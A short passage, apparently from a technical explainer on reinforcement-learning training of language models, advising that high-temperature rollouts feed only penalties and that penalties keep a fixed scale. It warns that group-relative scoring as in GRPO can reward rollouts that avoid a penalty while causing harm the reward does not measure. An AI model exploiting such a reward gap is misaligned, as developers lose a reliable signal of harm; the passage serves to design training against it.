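A developer can reduce the risk by using high-temperature rollouts only for penalties and taking task rewards only from ordinary rollouts. The penalties then need their own fixed scale. If the software scores them relative to the group, as GRPO does, every rollout that avoids a penalty gets a small reward, even if it caused harm that the reward doesn't measure.
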